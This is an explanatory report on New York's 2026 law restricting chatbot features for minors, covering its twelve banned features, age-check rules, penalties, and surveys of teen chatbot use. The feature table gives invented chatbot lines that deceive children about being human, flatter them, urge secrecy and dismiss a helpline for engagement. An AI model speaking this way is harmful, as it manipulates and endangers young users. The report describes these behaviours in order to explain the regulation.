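# Tech:NYC and Common Sense Media on New York's October 2026 law restricting chatbots for minors

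## What did New York sign, and who reacted?

On 28 October 2026, New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed a law that bars companies from offering users under 18 a chatbot with any of twelve kinds of "unsafe" feature. Tech:NYC, which represents technology companies in New York City, called the law vague and overbroad and warned that it could cut children off from AI learning tools. Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group that helped develop the bill, called it the strongest children's AI safety law in the country.

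The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) is five printed pages long and covers twelve kinds of chatbot feature. These range from the plainly dangerous, such as encouraging suicide, to things many chatbots do routinely, such as flattering the user or offering an opinion. An operator, the law's word for whoever provides the chatbot, must also check a user's age before offering any of these features. The state attorney general can sue for up to $25,000 per violation.

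### Homework helpers and companions

A chatbot is a computer program that people talk to in ordinary language, by typing or speaking, and that answers in the same way. The best-known ones, including OpenAI's ChatGPT and Google's Gemini, run on large language models, which are trained on enormous amounts of text to produce a fitting continuation of whatever a user writes. Because that training isn't specific to one task, the same program that explains long division to a child will also talk about a falling-out with a friend if the child brings it up.

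An AI companion is a chatbot that plays the part of a friend, partner or confidant. In 2025, New York legally defined it as a system that simulates a sustained human-like relationship with its user by remembering earlier sessions, asking unprompted questions about feelings, and keeping up a dialogue about personal matters. Some companies sell products for exactly this purpose, such as Character.AI, where users can create a character and chat with it. But other chatbots can do these things too. A tutoring program is more useful if it remembers which pupil got stuck on fractions last week, and a patient human tutor would probably also ask whether the pupil was getting frustrated.

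Yanes (2026), in *New law signed by Hochul bans AI chatbots pretending to be human*, reported a finding by the research organisation RAND that 19.2% of people aged 12 to 21 had turned to a chatbot for support when they were upset, anxious or under stress. RAND's examples were ChatGPT, Gemini, Meta AI and Character.AI. The figure applies only loosely to the New York debate, because it includes young adults and because asking ChatGPT for advice after a bad day is not the same as having a companion. Still, people also use most of these chatbots for schoolwork.

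Supporters and opponents of the law both start from this overlap. When the legislature passed the bill, James Steyer, the founder of Common Sense Media (2026), warned of chatbots that "can quickly turn from being a homework helper" into a sexualised relationship or even a "suicide coach". He sees this as a reason to regulate the homework helper too. The Business Council of New York State, the state's main business lobby, wants a narrower definition instead. Its memo to legislators, *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)*, objected that an earlier draft's definition covered products such as tutoring and homework tools in schools and libraries.

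On this point the legislature sided with Steyer. The law applies to any "covered AI companion", which includes every generative AI system (one that produces new text, images or sound) with a natural language interface that gives "ongoing, adaptive responses". It exempts some single-purpose tools, such as a customer service bot that can't talk about anything else. ChatGPT fits the general definition about as well as Character.AI does, so the word "companion" in the law's title is a bit misleading. Operators may still offer minors (anyone under 18) a chatbot that lacks the forbidden features.

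The 2025 companion law, which supplied the narrower definition, stays in force alongside the new one but requires much less of operators. They must have a way to detect signs of suicidal thinking and refer the user to a crisis service, and they must remind users that they are not talking to a human at least once a day and again in chats that run past three hours, according to the New York State Senate. The attorney general has enforced that law since November 2025, and the fines help pay for suicide prevention, as WSHU (2025), a public radio station, reported. The companion law protects both adults and children and does not regulate the companion's personality, while the new chatbot law covers only minors and mainly regulates personality.

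### The two groups

Tech:NYC is a membership organisation that lobbies for the technology sector in New York City and in Albany, the state capital. In June 2025, Tech:NYC (2025) warned that several bills the legislature had just passed would "squander our state's position as a leader in AI". These included the RAISE Act, which regulates developers of the most advanced AI models. Some of the companies Tech:NYC represents would have to comply with the chatbot law, so its claims warrant checking against the law's text, though not dismissal.

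Common Sense Media is a national nonprofit that rates films, games and apps for parents, publishes research on children and technology, and lobbies for legislation. It says it reaches more than 150 million users worldwide and over 1.4 million educators, and it presents itself as the voice of children and families. By its own account, the group worked for more than a year to pass the bill and brought dozens of parents and partner organisations to Albany for two lobby days. Its description of the law as the strongest of its kind is therefore partly an assessment of its own work.

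### From January to October

Two Democrats, Senator Kristen Gonzalez and Assemblymember Alex Bores, sponsored the bill. Gonzalez chairs the State Senate's Committee on Internet and Technology. Bores was running for Congress in New York's 12th district when the bill passed, and had made AI regulation one of his main causes. Thirteen other senators, including three Republicans, co-sponsored the Senate version.

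Attorney General Letitia James, the state's chief legal officer, had a larger role than most supporters. Gonzalez developed the bill with James's office and Common Sense Media, according to the New York State Senate's *State Senator Kristen Gonzalez Introduces Bill to Protect Minors from AI Chatbots*. Common Sense Media's fact sheet for legislators, *Prohibition on Unsafe Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026), went a little further and described the bill as written in partnership with James. The finished law gives nearly all the later work to her office, which will therefore be the first to interpret wording it helped choose. The office runs a website for complaints, brings the lawsuits and may write detailed regulations, including rules on how operators check ages.

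The main dates are these:

- 27 January 2026: Gonzalez introduces the bill in the Senate. The Assembly version follows on 3 March, according to FastDemocracy's *Prohibits artificial intelligence companions from using features which are considered unsafe* (2026).
- 4 June: the Senate passes the bill unanimously, as reported in Pluribus News' *New York lawmakers expand chatbot protections for kids*.
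- 5 June: the Assembly passes it, also unanimously, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill* (2026).
- 1 July: the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade association in Washington, asks Hochul for a veto. CCIA (2026) objects to "vague and subjective definitions" and wants the law to cover users under 13 instead of under 18.
- 28 October: Hochul signs.
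- 1 January 2027: the law takes effect.

Reports differ on the day of the signing. Gioino (2026), in Fortune's *New York just banned AI chatbots from pretending to be human*, put it on Tuesday, 27 October. The Associated Press, in ABC News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026), and Yanes in Newsday both put it on Wednesday the 28th. Wednesday is almost certainly right. The Fortune piece is time-stamped six o'clock on Wednesday morning, so Gioino may have been working from an advance announcement by the governor's office. The governor's office said only that the rules would begin "in the coming months", as Stanciuc (2026) noted in *New York bans AI chatbots from pretending to be human with kids*, but the act sets the date at 1 January, which gives operators 65 days from the signing to comply.

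### The signing and the campaign

Hochul signed the law six days before the election in which she was seeking another term as governor. Reining in large technology companies had been one of her campaign's main themes since at least June. She also spoke at a Common Sense Media summit on the day of the signing, and BKReader's *New York Lawmakers Crack Down on AI* uses a photo her office took there.

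At the signing, Hochul shared a letter from a Californian mother whose 16-year-old son had died by suicide after long exchanges with a chatbot. Hochul said the boy hadn't told his parents what he intended, "but he had spoken to a chatbot about it", according to LaCasse in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*. The details match the case of Adam Raine, whom Hochul cited that day and who died in 2025 after talking to ChatGPT. His family has sued OpenAI, and his parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, campaigned for the New York bill. Bores had also cited his death in June, when he asked the Assembly to vote for the bill.

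California's governor, Gavin Newsom, had already signed a law in September requiring chatbot developers to assess risks to children and submit to independent audits. Earlier in October, eight states had sued OpenAI, alleging among other things that ChatGPT had harmed children. Congress had done little, which gave governors an opportunity to be seen acting on the issue, although President Trump had warned states against regulating AI at all.

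The election probably explains the date and staging of the signing better than it explains the policy. No legislator in either chamber voted against the bill, so a veto would have been hard to defend in any year. Hochul had also proposed chatbot safeguards in 2025, well before the final stretch of the campaign, and those became the companion law. She continued after the election, and by 24 November she had signed a five-year ban on the sale of AI-enabled children's toys, as Hughes (2026) reported in *Sale of AI-enabled children's toys to be banned in NY*.

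### How a New York bill becomes law

The New York Senate and Assembly must pass the same text, so sponsors usually introduce matching bills, in this case S9051 and A10379, and keep their wording aligned. Each time a sponsor amends a bill, its number gets a new letter at the end, so S9051B is the second amended version of the Senate bill and A10379C is the third amended version of the Assembly bill. The letters matter because an objection to an early version may concern wording that is no longer there.

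After a bill passes both chambers, the legislature decides when to send it to the governor. In practice, legislative leaders and the governor's staff agree on the timing over the rest of the year, so a bill that passed in the first week of June could still be waiting for a signature in the last week of October. Once the bill arrives, the governor has ten days to sign or veto it, not counting Sundays, or thirty days if the legislature has adjourned. Two thirds of each chamber can override a veto.

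Once signed, a New York bill becomes a numbered chapter of that year's laws. The chatbot law is chapter 368, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York Bans Unsafe AI Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026), a blog post that cites the Senate's bill page.

The governor can't rewrite a bill before signing it, so governors bargain instead. Hochul's staff can tell the sponsors that she will sign if the legislature promises to pass a second bill, usually early in the next session, that changes the first. New Yorkers call the second bill a chapter amendment because it amends a chapter that is already law. The governor signs the original text, and it is the law until the amendment passes, even though everyone involved knows that parts of it are about to change.

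The legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, technology companies lobbied against it, and Hochul proposed changes that would scale it back. In December she signed the original bill while lawmakers agreed to make her changes the following year, according to Ha (2025) in *New York Governor Kathy Hochul signs RAISE Act to regulate AI safety*, a TechCrunch report. Hochul and lawmakers had settled on the revised version that same day, according to Bloomberg Government's *Hochul Signs AI Curbs Bill Opposed by Tech Industry* (2025). Six months after its warning about squandered leadership, Tech:NYC (2025) called the revised version's closer match with California's AI law "a positive step" and thanked Hochul for her leadership.

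A trade group that objects to a bill after it has passed can therefore hope to change it, since it has seen a law softened at this stage before. The chatbot law leaves less time for changes before it takes effect. The legislature's next regular session opens in the first full week of January 2027, a few days after that date. Unless legislative leaders call members back early, operators will first have to comply with the text that Hochul signed.

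## What may a chatbot no longer do with a minor in New York?

From 1 January 2027, an operator may not give a minor in New York a chatbot with any "unsafe AI companion features". The New York State Senate's text of the law lists twelve kinds, lettered (a) to (l), and describes nearly all of them by the output they produce. A design feature counts if it produces that output "at any point" in an exchange, so a chatbot that declares its love for a child has the feature even if the previous hour of conversation was acceptable.

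| Group | Letter | What the feature does | Invented example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Posing as a human or a friend | (a) | Suggests that the chatbot is a real or fictional human, is alive or has human emotions | "I'm Maya, I'm sixteen and I grew up in Queens." |
| | (b) | Implies a personal or professional relationship, or a position of authority | "You're my best friend." |
| | (g) | Deceives minors about the chatbot being a machine without feelings | "They make me say I'm a program, but you know better." |
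| Opinions, flattery and feelings | (c) | Frames output as the chatbot's own opinion or as an emotional appeal | "I like your first poem more." |
| | (d) | Flatters the user or is sycophantic | "You're so much smarter than your classmates." |
| | (e) | Brings up the user's emotions unasked | "You seem down tonight. Is something wrong at home?" |
| Old personal information | (f) | Uses health or personal information from over twelve hours ago or an earlier session | "Last week you told me your parents were splitting up." |
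| Self-harm, secrecy and sex | (i) | Endorses, promotes or facilitates suicide, self-harm, disordered eating, or drug or alcohol misuse | "Your parents won't notice if two beers go missing." |
| | (j) | Encourages secrecy, isolation or not seeking help | "Let's keep this between the two of us." |
| | (k) | Puts keeping the user engaged above the chatbot's safety guardrails | "Forget the helpline. Let's get back to our story." |
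| | (l) | Produces, describes or facilitates sexually explicit conduct or child sexual abuse material | Any sexually explicit scene in a story |
| Later additions | (h) | Simulates companionship or deceives minors in some other way that the attorney general identifies | "Day 40 of our friendship! Don't break the streak." |

### How far the twelve features reach

Paragraph (a) covers fictional humans as well as real ones. A chatbot that plays Sherlock Holmes in a mystery game presents itself as a human character, even if the child set up the game and knows what is going on. The act has no exception for play. A talking dragon probably counts too, because the paragraph also covers characters that are alive or have human emotions.

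Paragraph (b) rules out professional relationships and authority figures as well as friendship and romance, so a chatbot can't speak to a minor "as your therapist", "as your coach" or "as your tutor".

The ban on deception in (g) overlaps with (a) but has a wider test. An output is deceptive if it has the "capacity or tendency" to deceive minors, including "credulous and unthinking minors". The attorney general therefore doesn't have to show that the operator meant to deceive anyone or that any child was deceived. A reply can break the rule if a trusting 8-year-old might believe it, even if a 17-year-old wouldn't.

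The chatbot may not give an opinion even when the child asks for one, because (c) applies to "prompted or unprompted" outputs. If a 15-year-old asks which of two poems is better, the chatbot can compare their rhythm and imagery but can't say which one it prefers. Much of this is phrasing, and an operator could probably comply with most of the restriction by stopping the chatbot from using phrases such as "I think" and "I love".

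Paragraph (e) lets a chatbot address a minor's emotions only in direct response to the minor raising them. If a girl writes that she has had a horrible day, the chatbot may reply to that, but if she asks about triangles, it may not remark that she seems sad, even if she is. Paragraph (d), on flattery and sycophancy (agreeing with or praising users because it pleases them), is the shortest of the twelve, and the act defines neither word.

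Paragraph (f) bars the chatbot from using health or personal information that it acquired more than twelve hours earlier or in any previous session. If a boy mentions an asthma attack at 4 p.m., closes the app and opens a new session at 5 p.m., the chatbot may not use the remark. If he keeps the first session open, it may use the remark until 4 a.m. the next day.

Hochul overstated this part at the signing when she said, as LaCasse reported, "No longer will chatbots be allowed to keep sensitive information" about a minor's health. The restriction in (f) covers only the use of such information, and nothing else in the act forbids an operator to store it. The restriction also has no exception for safety. Suppose a child tells a chatbot on Monday that she is thinking about suicide and comes back on Tuesday with a question about medicines. The chatbot is not allowed to take Monday's conversation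 into account when it answers, even to be more careful.

Among the paragraphs on harm, (i) covers facilitating as well as encouraging. A reply that disapproves of under-age drinking but explains where to buy alcohol without identification would still violate it. Paragraph (k) applies only where the aim of keeping children talking overrides the chatbot's own safety guardrails. Operators may otherwise design a chatbot with that aim, and the paragraph places little limit on an operator that built few guardrails. Paragraph (l) uses the definition of "sexually explicit conduct" from federal criminal law on the sexual exploitation of children, which concerns explicit sex acts. Flirting falls outside that definition, though a flirtatious chatbot would usually violate (a) or (b).

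Item (h) lets the attorney general add features by regulation. Bot Mutiny found no regulation under the law two days after the signing, so for now (h) probably forbids nothing. But the phrase "as identified via regulations" might apply only to the deceptive features, in which case all simulated companionship would be unlawful from the first day. The law firm Fox Rothschild listed simulated companionship among the banned features without mentioning regulations. Still, the phrase more naturally applies to simulated companionship too, since a flat ban on simulating a relationship would make most of (b) pointless.

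### Which chatbots, companies and users

The definition of a covered AI companion does not depend on what the product is for, so it reaches general assistants such as ChatGPT. Bot Mutiny treats their status as unsettled, which is fair in that no court or regulator has ruled on it. But other parts of the act also suggest that they are covered. The category "includes but is not limited to" AI companions in the 2025 sense, so it must contain something else. The act also exempts some customer service and research tools, which would hardly need an exemption if the law reached only companion apps.

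A start-up that builds a character app on another company's language model is an operator because it provides the chatbot to the user, so it has to deal with the twelve features itself. The definition also covers an operator's affiliates, subsidiaries and owners. The act sets no minimum revenue or user count, so a two-person firm has the same duties as OpenAI.

The law protects users who are physically in New York, wherever they live, so a teenager from Texas gets the restricted chatbot while visiting Manhattan, and a teenager from Brooklyn may get the unrestricted one while on holiday in New Jersey. Operators that don't want to track location could apply New York's rules everywhere.

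### The three exemptions

The prohibition does not apply to a chatbot that an operator makes available solely for one of these purposes:

- customer service, including information about a business's products or a customer's account, provided that the chatbot is unable to respond on other topics;
- efficiency improvements, research or technical assistance, provided that the chatbot is unable to respond on other topics;
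- a business's internal purposes or employee productivity, with no condition about topics.

The "unable" condition is strict. A bank's chatbot that refuses every question unrelated to banking meets it. An airline's chatbot probably doesn't if a customer can persuade it to write a poem. Language models are fairly easy to persuade, so an operator that wants the exemption may need a separate filter that blocks off-topic questions before they reach the model. A coding assistant that will also discuss a break-up has the right purpose but fails the condition. The law does not, however, protect a 17-year-old shop worker when she uses her employer's internal chatbot, whatever topics it covers.

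An exemption lifts the whole prohibition, including the paragraphs on self-harm and sexual content. Read literally, this law would not stop an exempt customer service bot from promoting drug abuse, though a bot that can only discuss phone bills seems unlikely to do so.

### How the age rule works

The act defines a "covered minor" as a user whom the operator has "actual knowledge" is under 18. On its own, this definition would reward operators for never asking. Section 1801, which contains the prohibition, prevents that. It starts by forbidding unsafe features for every user in New York, then lifts the ban for a given user only if two things are both true:

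1. The user is not a covered minor, meaning that the operator doesn't know the user to be under 18.
2. The operator has used a permitted method of age assurance to establish that the user is not a minor.

Age assurance is any way of finding out whether someone is a minor, such as checking a passport or estimating age from a selfie.

| User's real age | What the operator has done | May it provide the unsafe features? |
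| --- | --- | --- |
| 15 | Learned the user's age | No |
| 15 | Made no check | No |
| 45 | Made no check | No |
| 45 | Made a permitted check, with the result "adult" | Yes |
| 16 | Made a permitted check, with the mistaken result "adult" | Yes, until it learns the real age |

An operator must therefore treat anyone whose age it hasn't checked as a minor. A 45-year-old New Yorker who declines an age check gets a chatbot that offers no opinions and can't bring up last week's conversation about her divorce.

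The law's wording is circular at one point. The operator must "determine that the covered user is not a covered minor", but a covered minor is defined as someone the operator already knows to be a minor. Read literally, this requires the operator to determine what it already knows. Section 1804, on age checks, refers to a user's "minor or adult status", which makes it clear enough that the operator is meant to determine whether the user is a minor.

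Fox Rothschild regards this as a departure from earlier laws on AI companions. Most of those laws protect minors only where the operator "knows or has reason to believe" that a user is under 18, whereas New York's in effect requires operators to find out. Operators can avoid age checks by removing the twelve features for everyone in the state, but if they want to keep any of them for adults, they will have to ask those adults to prove their age.

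### Which age checks count in January

Section 1801 accepts the age assurance methods that New York permits under Article 45 of the General Business Law. Article 45 is the Stop Addictive Feeds Exploitation (SAFE) for Kids Act, which restricts personalised social media feeds and night-time notifications for minors. The attorney general released the Act's final rules on 28 July 2026, but they don't take effect until 25 January 2027, according to Inside Privacy's *New York Publishes Final SAFE for Kids Act Rules*.

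The chatbot law starts on 1 January, so for the first 24 days the Article 45 rules will not be in force. Section 1804 has fallback rules for this situation:

- The method must reasonably guard against circumvention and reasonably limit how much of the information the operator keeps.
- An operator may take a user's word only if the user claims to be a minor. A box marked "I am over 18" is not enough.
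- The operator must offer more than one method. At least one must either work without government identification or keep the user anonymous to the operator.

Operators must also delete the information they collect as soon as the check is over, and may not use it for anything else unless another law requires them to. The attorney general could replace the fallback sooner, because the act authorises the office to make chatbot rules before 1 January.

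The Article 45 rules are much more specific. ZwillGen's *New York's Final Rules for Kids Set a New Benchmark* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes three permitted ways to assess a user's age. Age estimation analyses a physical or behavioural trait, such as a face in a selfie or a voice in a recording. Age inference uses verified information about the user, such as activity on the platform or records tied to an email address. Age verification uses identification or official records. An accredited third party must test and certify each method every year.

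The rules also cap the share of minors whom an age-check method may mistake for adults, at 1% for children aged 8 to 13 and 15% for 17-year-olds. A method that passes 150 out of 1,000 17-year-olds as adults still meets the standard. The chatbot's operator may then give those 150 the adult version as long as it doesn't learn their real age. Most of the minors who lawfully get the unsafe features this way will probably be close to 18.

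The attorney general wrote these rules for social media platforms, which had about six months to prepare, while chatbot operators have 89 days from the signing to 25 January. They can presumably buy age checks from the same certified suppliers, but the chatbot law refers only to permitted "methods" and doesn't specify which other Article 45 duties apply. Inside Privacy reports that those duties require platforms to keep test results for at least ten years and records of users' age checks for at least five. If these requirements also apply to chatbots, they would fall under the exception to the deletion rule.

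A court could also delay the Article 45 rules. Dickerson (2026), in *NetChoice sues N.Y, Vermont over kids' online laws*, reported that NetChoice, a technology trade group, has sued New York over the SAFE for Kids Act, arguing that it violates the First Amendment's guarantee of free speech. The group wants a federal judge to block the rules before they start, according to *NetChoice sues to block New York's social media feed rules* (2026). If the judge agrees, chatbot operators could be using the fallback for much longer than 24 days. But the judge could also block only the restrictions on feeds and leave the standards for age checks in place.

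### Penalties

Only the attorney general can enforce the law. Users and parents cannot sue under it, but it does not remove claims they may have under other law, such as negligence. The attorney general may go to court after a violation or when an operator "is about to" commit one. The office can ask for an order to stop, the return of money, the surrender of profits, damages, and civil penalties of up to $25,000 per violation. The Associated Press reports that an operator might also have to shut down its chatbot.

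The surrender of profits can include destroying unlawfully obtained data and "any algorithm trained in such data". Training a replacement model could cost a company more than the fines. The act doesn't explain when data counts as unlawfully obtained. Its most direct limits on handling data concern age checks, so the clearest case may be an operator that trains a model on selfies or identity documents collected for those checks.

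Several provisions aim to prevent evasion. Contract terms that waive or shift liability are void, so an operator can't use its terms of service to avoid the law. If a group of companies structured itself to avoid liability, and this would prevent the state from recovering money, a court must hold each affiliate liable for the full amount. The act also defines "responsible party" to include any individual who controls an operator's compliance, but never uses the term again. The definition may be left over from an earlier draft.

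The act doesn't define what counts as one violation, which is the biggest uncertainty. Suppose a chatbot has 1,000 minors among its New York users and gives each of them five flattering replies a day for 30 days.

| Way of counting | Violations | Maximum penalty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One per unsafe feature | 1 | $25,000 |
| One per user | 1,000 | $25 million |
| One per user per day | 30,000 | $750 million |
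| One per message | 150,000 | $3.75 billion |

The wording supports counting violations by user, since the unlawful act is to provide unsafe features "to a covered user". The definition of those features also begins with "one or more", which suggests that a company whose chatbot has three of them commits one violation per child, not three. A judge could also set a penalty far below the $25,000 maximum. Still, a small company that can't tell whether it risks $25,000 or $25 million has a strong reason to settle.

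### What the 2025 companion law already required

The 2025 companion law sets penalties of up to $15,000 a day, according to Manatt's *New York's Safeguards for AI Companions Are Now in Effect* and Mitrani's *New York's AI Companion Safeguard Law Takes Effect*. The maximum for the same 30 days would therefore be $450,000, however many users the chatbot had. The law mainly requires the crisis referrals and the reminders that the user is talking to a machine. Manatt notes that its definition of an AI companion leaves out customer service bots, productivity tools and internal business systems.

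The chatbot law expressly keeps the 2025 AI companion law in place. The 2025 law defines an AI companion as a system that does several things together, including asking unprompted questions about the user's emotions, but the chatbot law forbids operators to give minors that feature. On a strict reading, a chatbot that complies with the new law is therefore not an AI companion when it talks to a minor, so the 2025 law's duty to detect suicidal thinking and refer the user to a crisis service would not apply.

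The chatbot law forbids a chatbot to promote suicide or discourage a child from seeking help, but it doesn't itself require the chatbot to offer help. An operator would be unwise to rely on this argument, because a court might well look at the whole product, including the version for adults. Still, the gap is strange, given that Hochul cited a teenager's suicide in support of the law.

### Did Hochul agree to a chapter amendment?

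In June, supporters were already worried about later changes to the bill. The Tech Oversight Project (2026), which campaigns for tighter regulation of large technology companies, urged Hochul to sign it "as passed". She signed that text, but this doesn't rule out a chapter amendment, because a governor who has negotiated one also signs the original text. Neither LaCasse nor the Associated Press mentions an amendment, and both give 1 January as the start date.

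Two details from the blog Bot Mutiny hint that one may be coming. The blog saw a news report that gave the start date as 1 June 2027 and couldn't reconcile it with the act. It also noticed that the Senate's page for the bill lists an approval memo, numbered 6, which it had not read. An approval memo is a statement that a New York governor can file when signing a bill, and governors often use one to record changes they have agreed with the legislature. The chatbot law was the year's 368th chapter, so if the governor's office numbers its memos in order, Hochul had attached one to very few of the laws she had signed.

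A delay to June is plausible, but there is little evidence for it, and no amendment text appears to be public. Operators have to plan for 1 January because only the legislature can move the date. If it moved the date to 1 June, the fallback rules on age checks would matter much less, because the Article 45 rules should have been in force for four months by then, unless NetChoice wins its case.

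## Why did Common Sense Media praise the law?

Common Sense Media had been asking for rules like these since 2025. It wanted to keep chatbots that imitate a friend or partner away from everyone under 18, and to make companies check ages instead of taking a user's word. The New York law does both, and the group helped develop it. The group bases its case on surveys of teenagers, tests of chatbots and accounts from families who say a chatbot contributed to a child's death. This evidence is fairly strong on how many young people confide in chatbots and on what chatbots can tell them, but much weaker on how often young people come to harm.

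### What Steyer said

When Hochul signed the law, Steyer, the group's founder, called it "the strongest kids' AI safety bill in the country", according to the Associated Press report on ABC News. In a statement quoted by Yanes, he said AI companies offer young people features that are "dangerous, and even deadly", which he called "reckless endangerment of our children". When the legislature passed the bill in June, he called it "a huge victory for kids and families" in a Common Sense Media statement and said it was time to stop technology companies "from using our children as guinea pigs".

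Steyer's group had used the word "strongest" before. In October 2025 California's governor vetoed a chatbot bill that the group had sponsored, and Common Sense Media's *Big Tech Lobby Kills Critical Kids' AI Safety Legislation* (2025) said the bill would have been the nation's strongest. Three months later Steyer said the same of a proposed ballot measure in California. Neither claim contradicts the one about New York, since the bill never became law and the measure was only a proposal. But the group had helped to write or promote the bill, the ballot measure and the New York law.

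Steyer doesn't praise every child safety law. He called a chatbot law that California passed in 2025 "basically a Nothing Burger" and said industry pressure had watered it down, according to The Answer Detroit's *California governor signs law to protect kids from the risks of AI*. So his praise for New York's law is some evidence that the final text still contains most of what the group wanted.

The group is also close to the officials behind the law. Steyer and Attorney General James co-wrote a newspaper opinion piece in favour of chatbot rules. In May 2026, when Hochul and the legislature agreed on a separate law against online predators, Steyer said in a statement from Common Sense Media (2026) that his group was "very proud to partner with Governor Hochul". Gioino reported that her office later cited the group's survey when she signed the chatbot law. Advocacy groups often work this way,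 but these ties mean the governor's office is not an independent source for the group's figures.

### Why forbid features and not chatbots?

In its May 2026 fact sheet for legislators, Common Sense Media described how a child might come to trust a chatbot too much. The child starts with schoolwork and later moves on to personal topics, by which point they are more likely to take the replies as advice from a trusted friend than as a machine's output. The chatbot encourages this by mirroring the child's emotions, constantly validating what they write and always being available. The resulting attachment gives the chatbot undue influence, makes harm harder to recognise and can displace real relationships.

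If this is right, blocking dangerous topics isn't enough, because a bad suggestion is more persuasive when it seems to come from a friend. Common Sense Media's *AI Companions Decoded* therefore recommended checking companion apps for manipulation and emotional dependency, "not just the topics companions will discuss". Banning companion apps wouldn't be enough either because, according to the fact sheet, even more young people use general-purpose chatbots, which can do the same kinds of harm. Banning all chatbots for minors would prevent those harms but would also take away homework help. Forbidding the features that imitate a relationship is a way to avoid the harms and keep the homework help.

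Common Sense Media had already roughly listed those features in its *AI Risk Assessment* (2025), a review of Character.AI that distinguished companions from chatbots such as ChatGPT by what they do. Companions generally use personal pronouns, describe feelings, express opinions, take on a character and keep up a "relationship" across several conversations. New York now forbids most of these features. The review also suggested that a teenager who wants someone to listen may be at less risk with a standard assistant than with a companion. That supports the idea that an ordinary chatbot becomes safer without companion features, although the group offered this comparison as a possibility, not a test result.

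The fact sheet describes an earlier draft of the bill, which took the same basic approach as the signed law but differed in some details. For example, the fact sheet lists the penalty as $5,000 per violation, while the law allows up to $25,000.

### How many young people confide in chatbots?

The group's best-known figures come from its report *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* (Robb and Mann, 2025), which found that 72% of American teenagers have used an AI companion and 52% use one regularly. NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, surveyed 1,060 teenagers aged 13 to 17 between 30 April and 14 May 2025. Of these, 719 came from a panel recruited from randomly chosen households and 341 from a commercial panel. NORC weighted the answers to match the teenage population and put the margin of error at 4.2 percentage points.

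That is a decent sample, so the main uncertainty is what the teenagers counted as AI companions. The survey defined them as "digital friends or characters you can text or talk with", and gave Character.AI and Replika as examples. It asked teenagers to include ChatGPT or Claude if they used it as a companion, but to leave out homework helpers. But one of the listed uses was to "chat about your day, interests, or anything on your mind", which covers a lot of casual conversation. Michael Robb, one of the report's two authors, told Education Week (2025) that he wondered whether some teenagers had counted ordinary chatbot use, though he thought a lot of them were probably using companions even so.

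"Regularly" meant at least a few times a month, and 13% of the teenagers used a companion every day. A third used companions for social interaction or relationships, including 12% who used them for emotional or mental health support, 9% who treated one as a friend or best friend, and 8% who used them for romantic or flirtatious interactions. Teenagers could choose more than one answer, and the most common, at 46%, was that they saw a companion as a tool or program. The smaller figures are more relevant to the law than the 72%.

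*AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents* (McBain, Cantor and colleagues, 2026), a study from outside Common Sense Media on a narrower question, reported that 19.2% of respondents to the RAND survey had turned to a chatbot when upset or under stress. RAND invited 1,727 people aged 12 to 21 in November 2025, and 1,009 responded. The rate was highest among those aged 18 to 21, at 24.1%. Excluding them, the rate was about 16% among under-18s, the group that the New York law protects.

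About 43% of those who had asked a chatbot for such advice did so at least monthly, and 63% had told no one about it. A similar survey the year before had produced a figure of 13.1%, according to RAND's *Nearly 1 in 5 U.S. Adolescents and Young Adults Use AI Chatbots* (2026). Slight differences in wording between the two surveys may explain some of the increase, but probably not all of it.

Common Sense Media's newer survey, *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026), included a broader question. The polling firm SSRS questioned 1,204 children aged 9 to 17 in March 2026. Of those who used AI, 37% had discussed their feelings or personal problems with it. But only 5% of all the children said they would go to a chatbot first with such problems, while 56% chose a trusted adult and 32% a friend.

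| Survey | Who answered | What counted | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Robb and Mann | Ages 13 to 17, spring 2025 | Ever used an AI companion | 72% |
| Robb and Mann | Ages 13 to 17, spring 2025 | Uses a companion a few times a month or more | 52% |
| Robb and Mann | Ages 13 to 17, spring 2025 | Uses companions for social interaction or relationships | 33% |
| RAND | Ages 12 to 21, November 2025 | Ever asked a chatbot for help with difficult feelings | 19.2% |
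| Common Sense Media | Ages 9 to 17, March 2026 | Ever discussed feelings or personal problems with AI | About 32% (37% of AI users) |

The group's campaign material sometimes slightly overstates its own figures. In a January 2026 press release published by the New York State Senate, Steyer said "three in four teens use AI companions", although the 72% includes teenagers who had tried one once. The fact sheet said that a third of teenagers had felt uncomfortable with a chatbot's behaviour, but in the survey this was a third of those who had used a companion, or about a quarter of all teenagers. Similarly, Common Sense Media's *We're crash-testing AI* gave the 37% as a share of all tweens and teens.

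Definitions can change the results even more than this. McBain, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Prevalence of Mental Health Discussions in Publicly Available Generative AI Conversations*, cited the 72% as one of several estimates that are hard to compare. They used a language model to sort 620,699 ChatGPT conversations from a public collection, which is not limited to teenagers. The share about mental health was 0.21% when they counted only real people explicitly seeking help with a psychological problem, and 4.9%, about 23 times as high, when they counted any conversation that touched on the subject. These are shares of conversations, not people, so they don't contradict the surveys, because a person who asks for help once in 500 conversations would still answer yes to RAND's question.

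### How strong is the evidence of harm?

None of these surveys measures how many young people chatbots have harmed. Robb and Mann argued that with so many users, harm to even a small percentage would affect a significant number of teenagers. This is true, but we can't estimate that percentage from their survey, because they surveyed teenagers at only one point in time and relied on what they reported about themselves.

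Some of the survey's findings are worrying. A third of users had chosen to discuss something important with a companion instead of a person, and 34% had felt uncomfortable with something a companion did. But 80% of users spent more time with friends than with companions, and only 6% did the opposite. And 39% had used social skills in real life that they had practised with a companion. The survey therefore gives little support to the claim that companions are displacing real relationships for most users, though this could be true of the 6%.

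The group's 2026 survey found a link between AI use and loneliness. Among children who used AI daily, 54% felt lonely at least some of the time, compared with 33% of those who used it less than once a month or never. Daily users also rated their happiness slightly lower, at 7.9 out of 10, compared with 8.5 for children who never used AI. The group acknowledged in its report that AI might be making children lonely, lonely children might be turning to AI, or something else might explain both.

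RAND's results are mixed too. Of the young people who had asked a chatbot for mental health advice, 92% found it at least somewhat helpful. McBain, Cantor and colleagues cautioned that this may partly reflect chatbots' tendency to flatter, and they did not assess the advice itself. They also found that chatbot use was more common among young people who had recently talked to a doctor about their mental health, so at least some of them were using a chatbot in addition to professional care.

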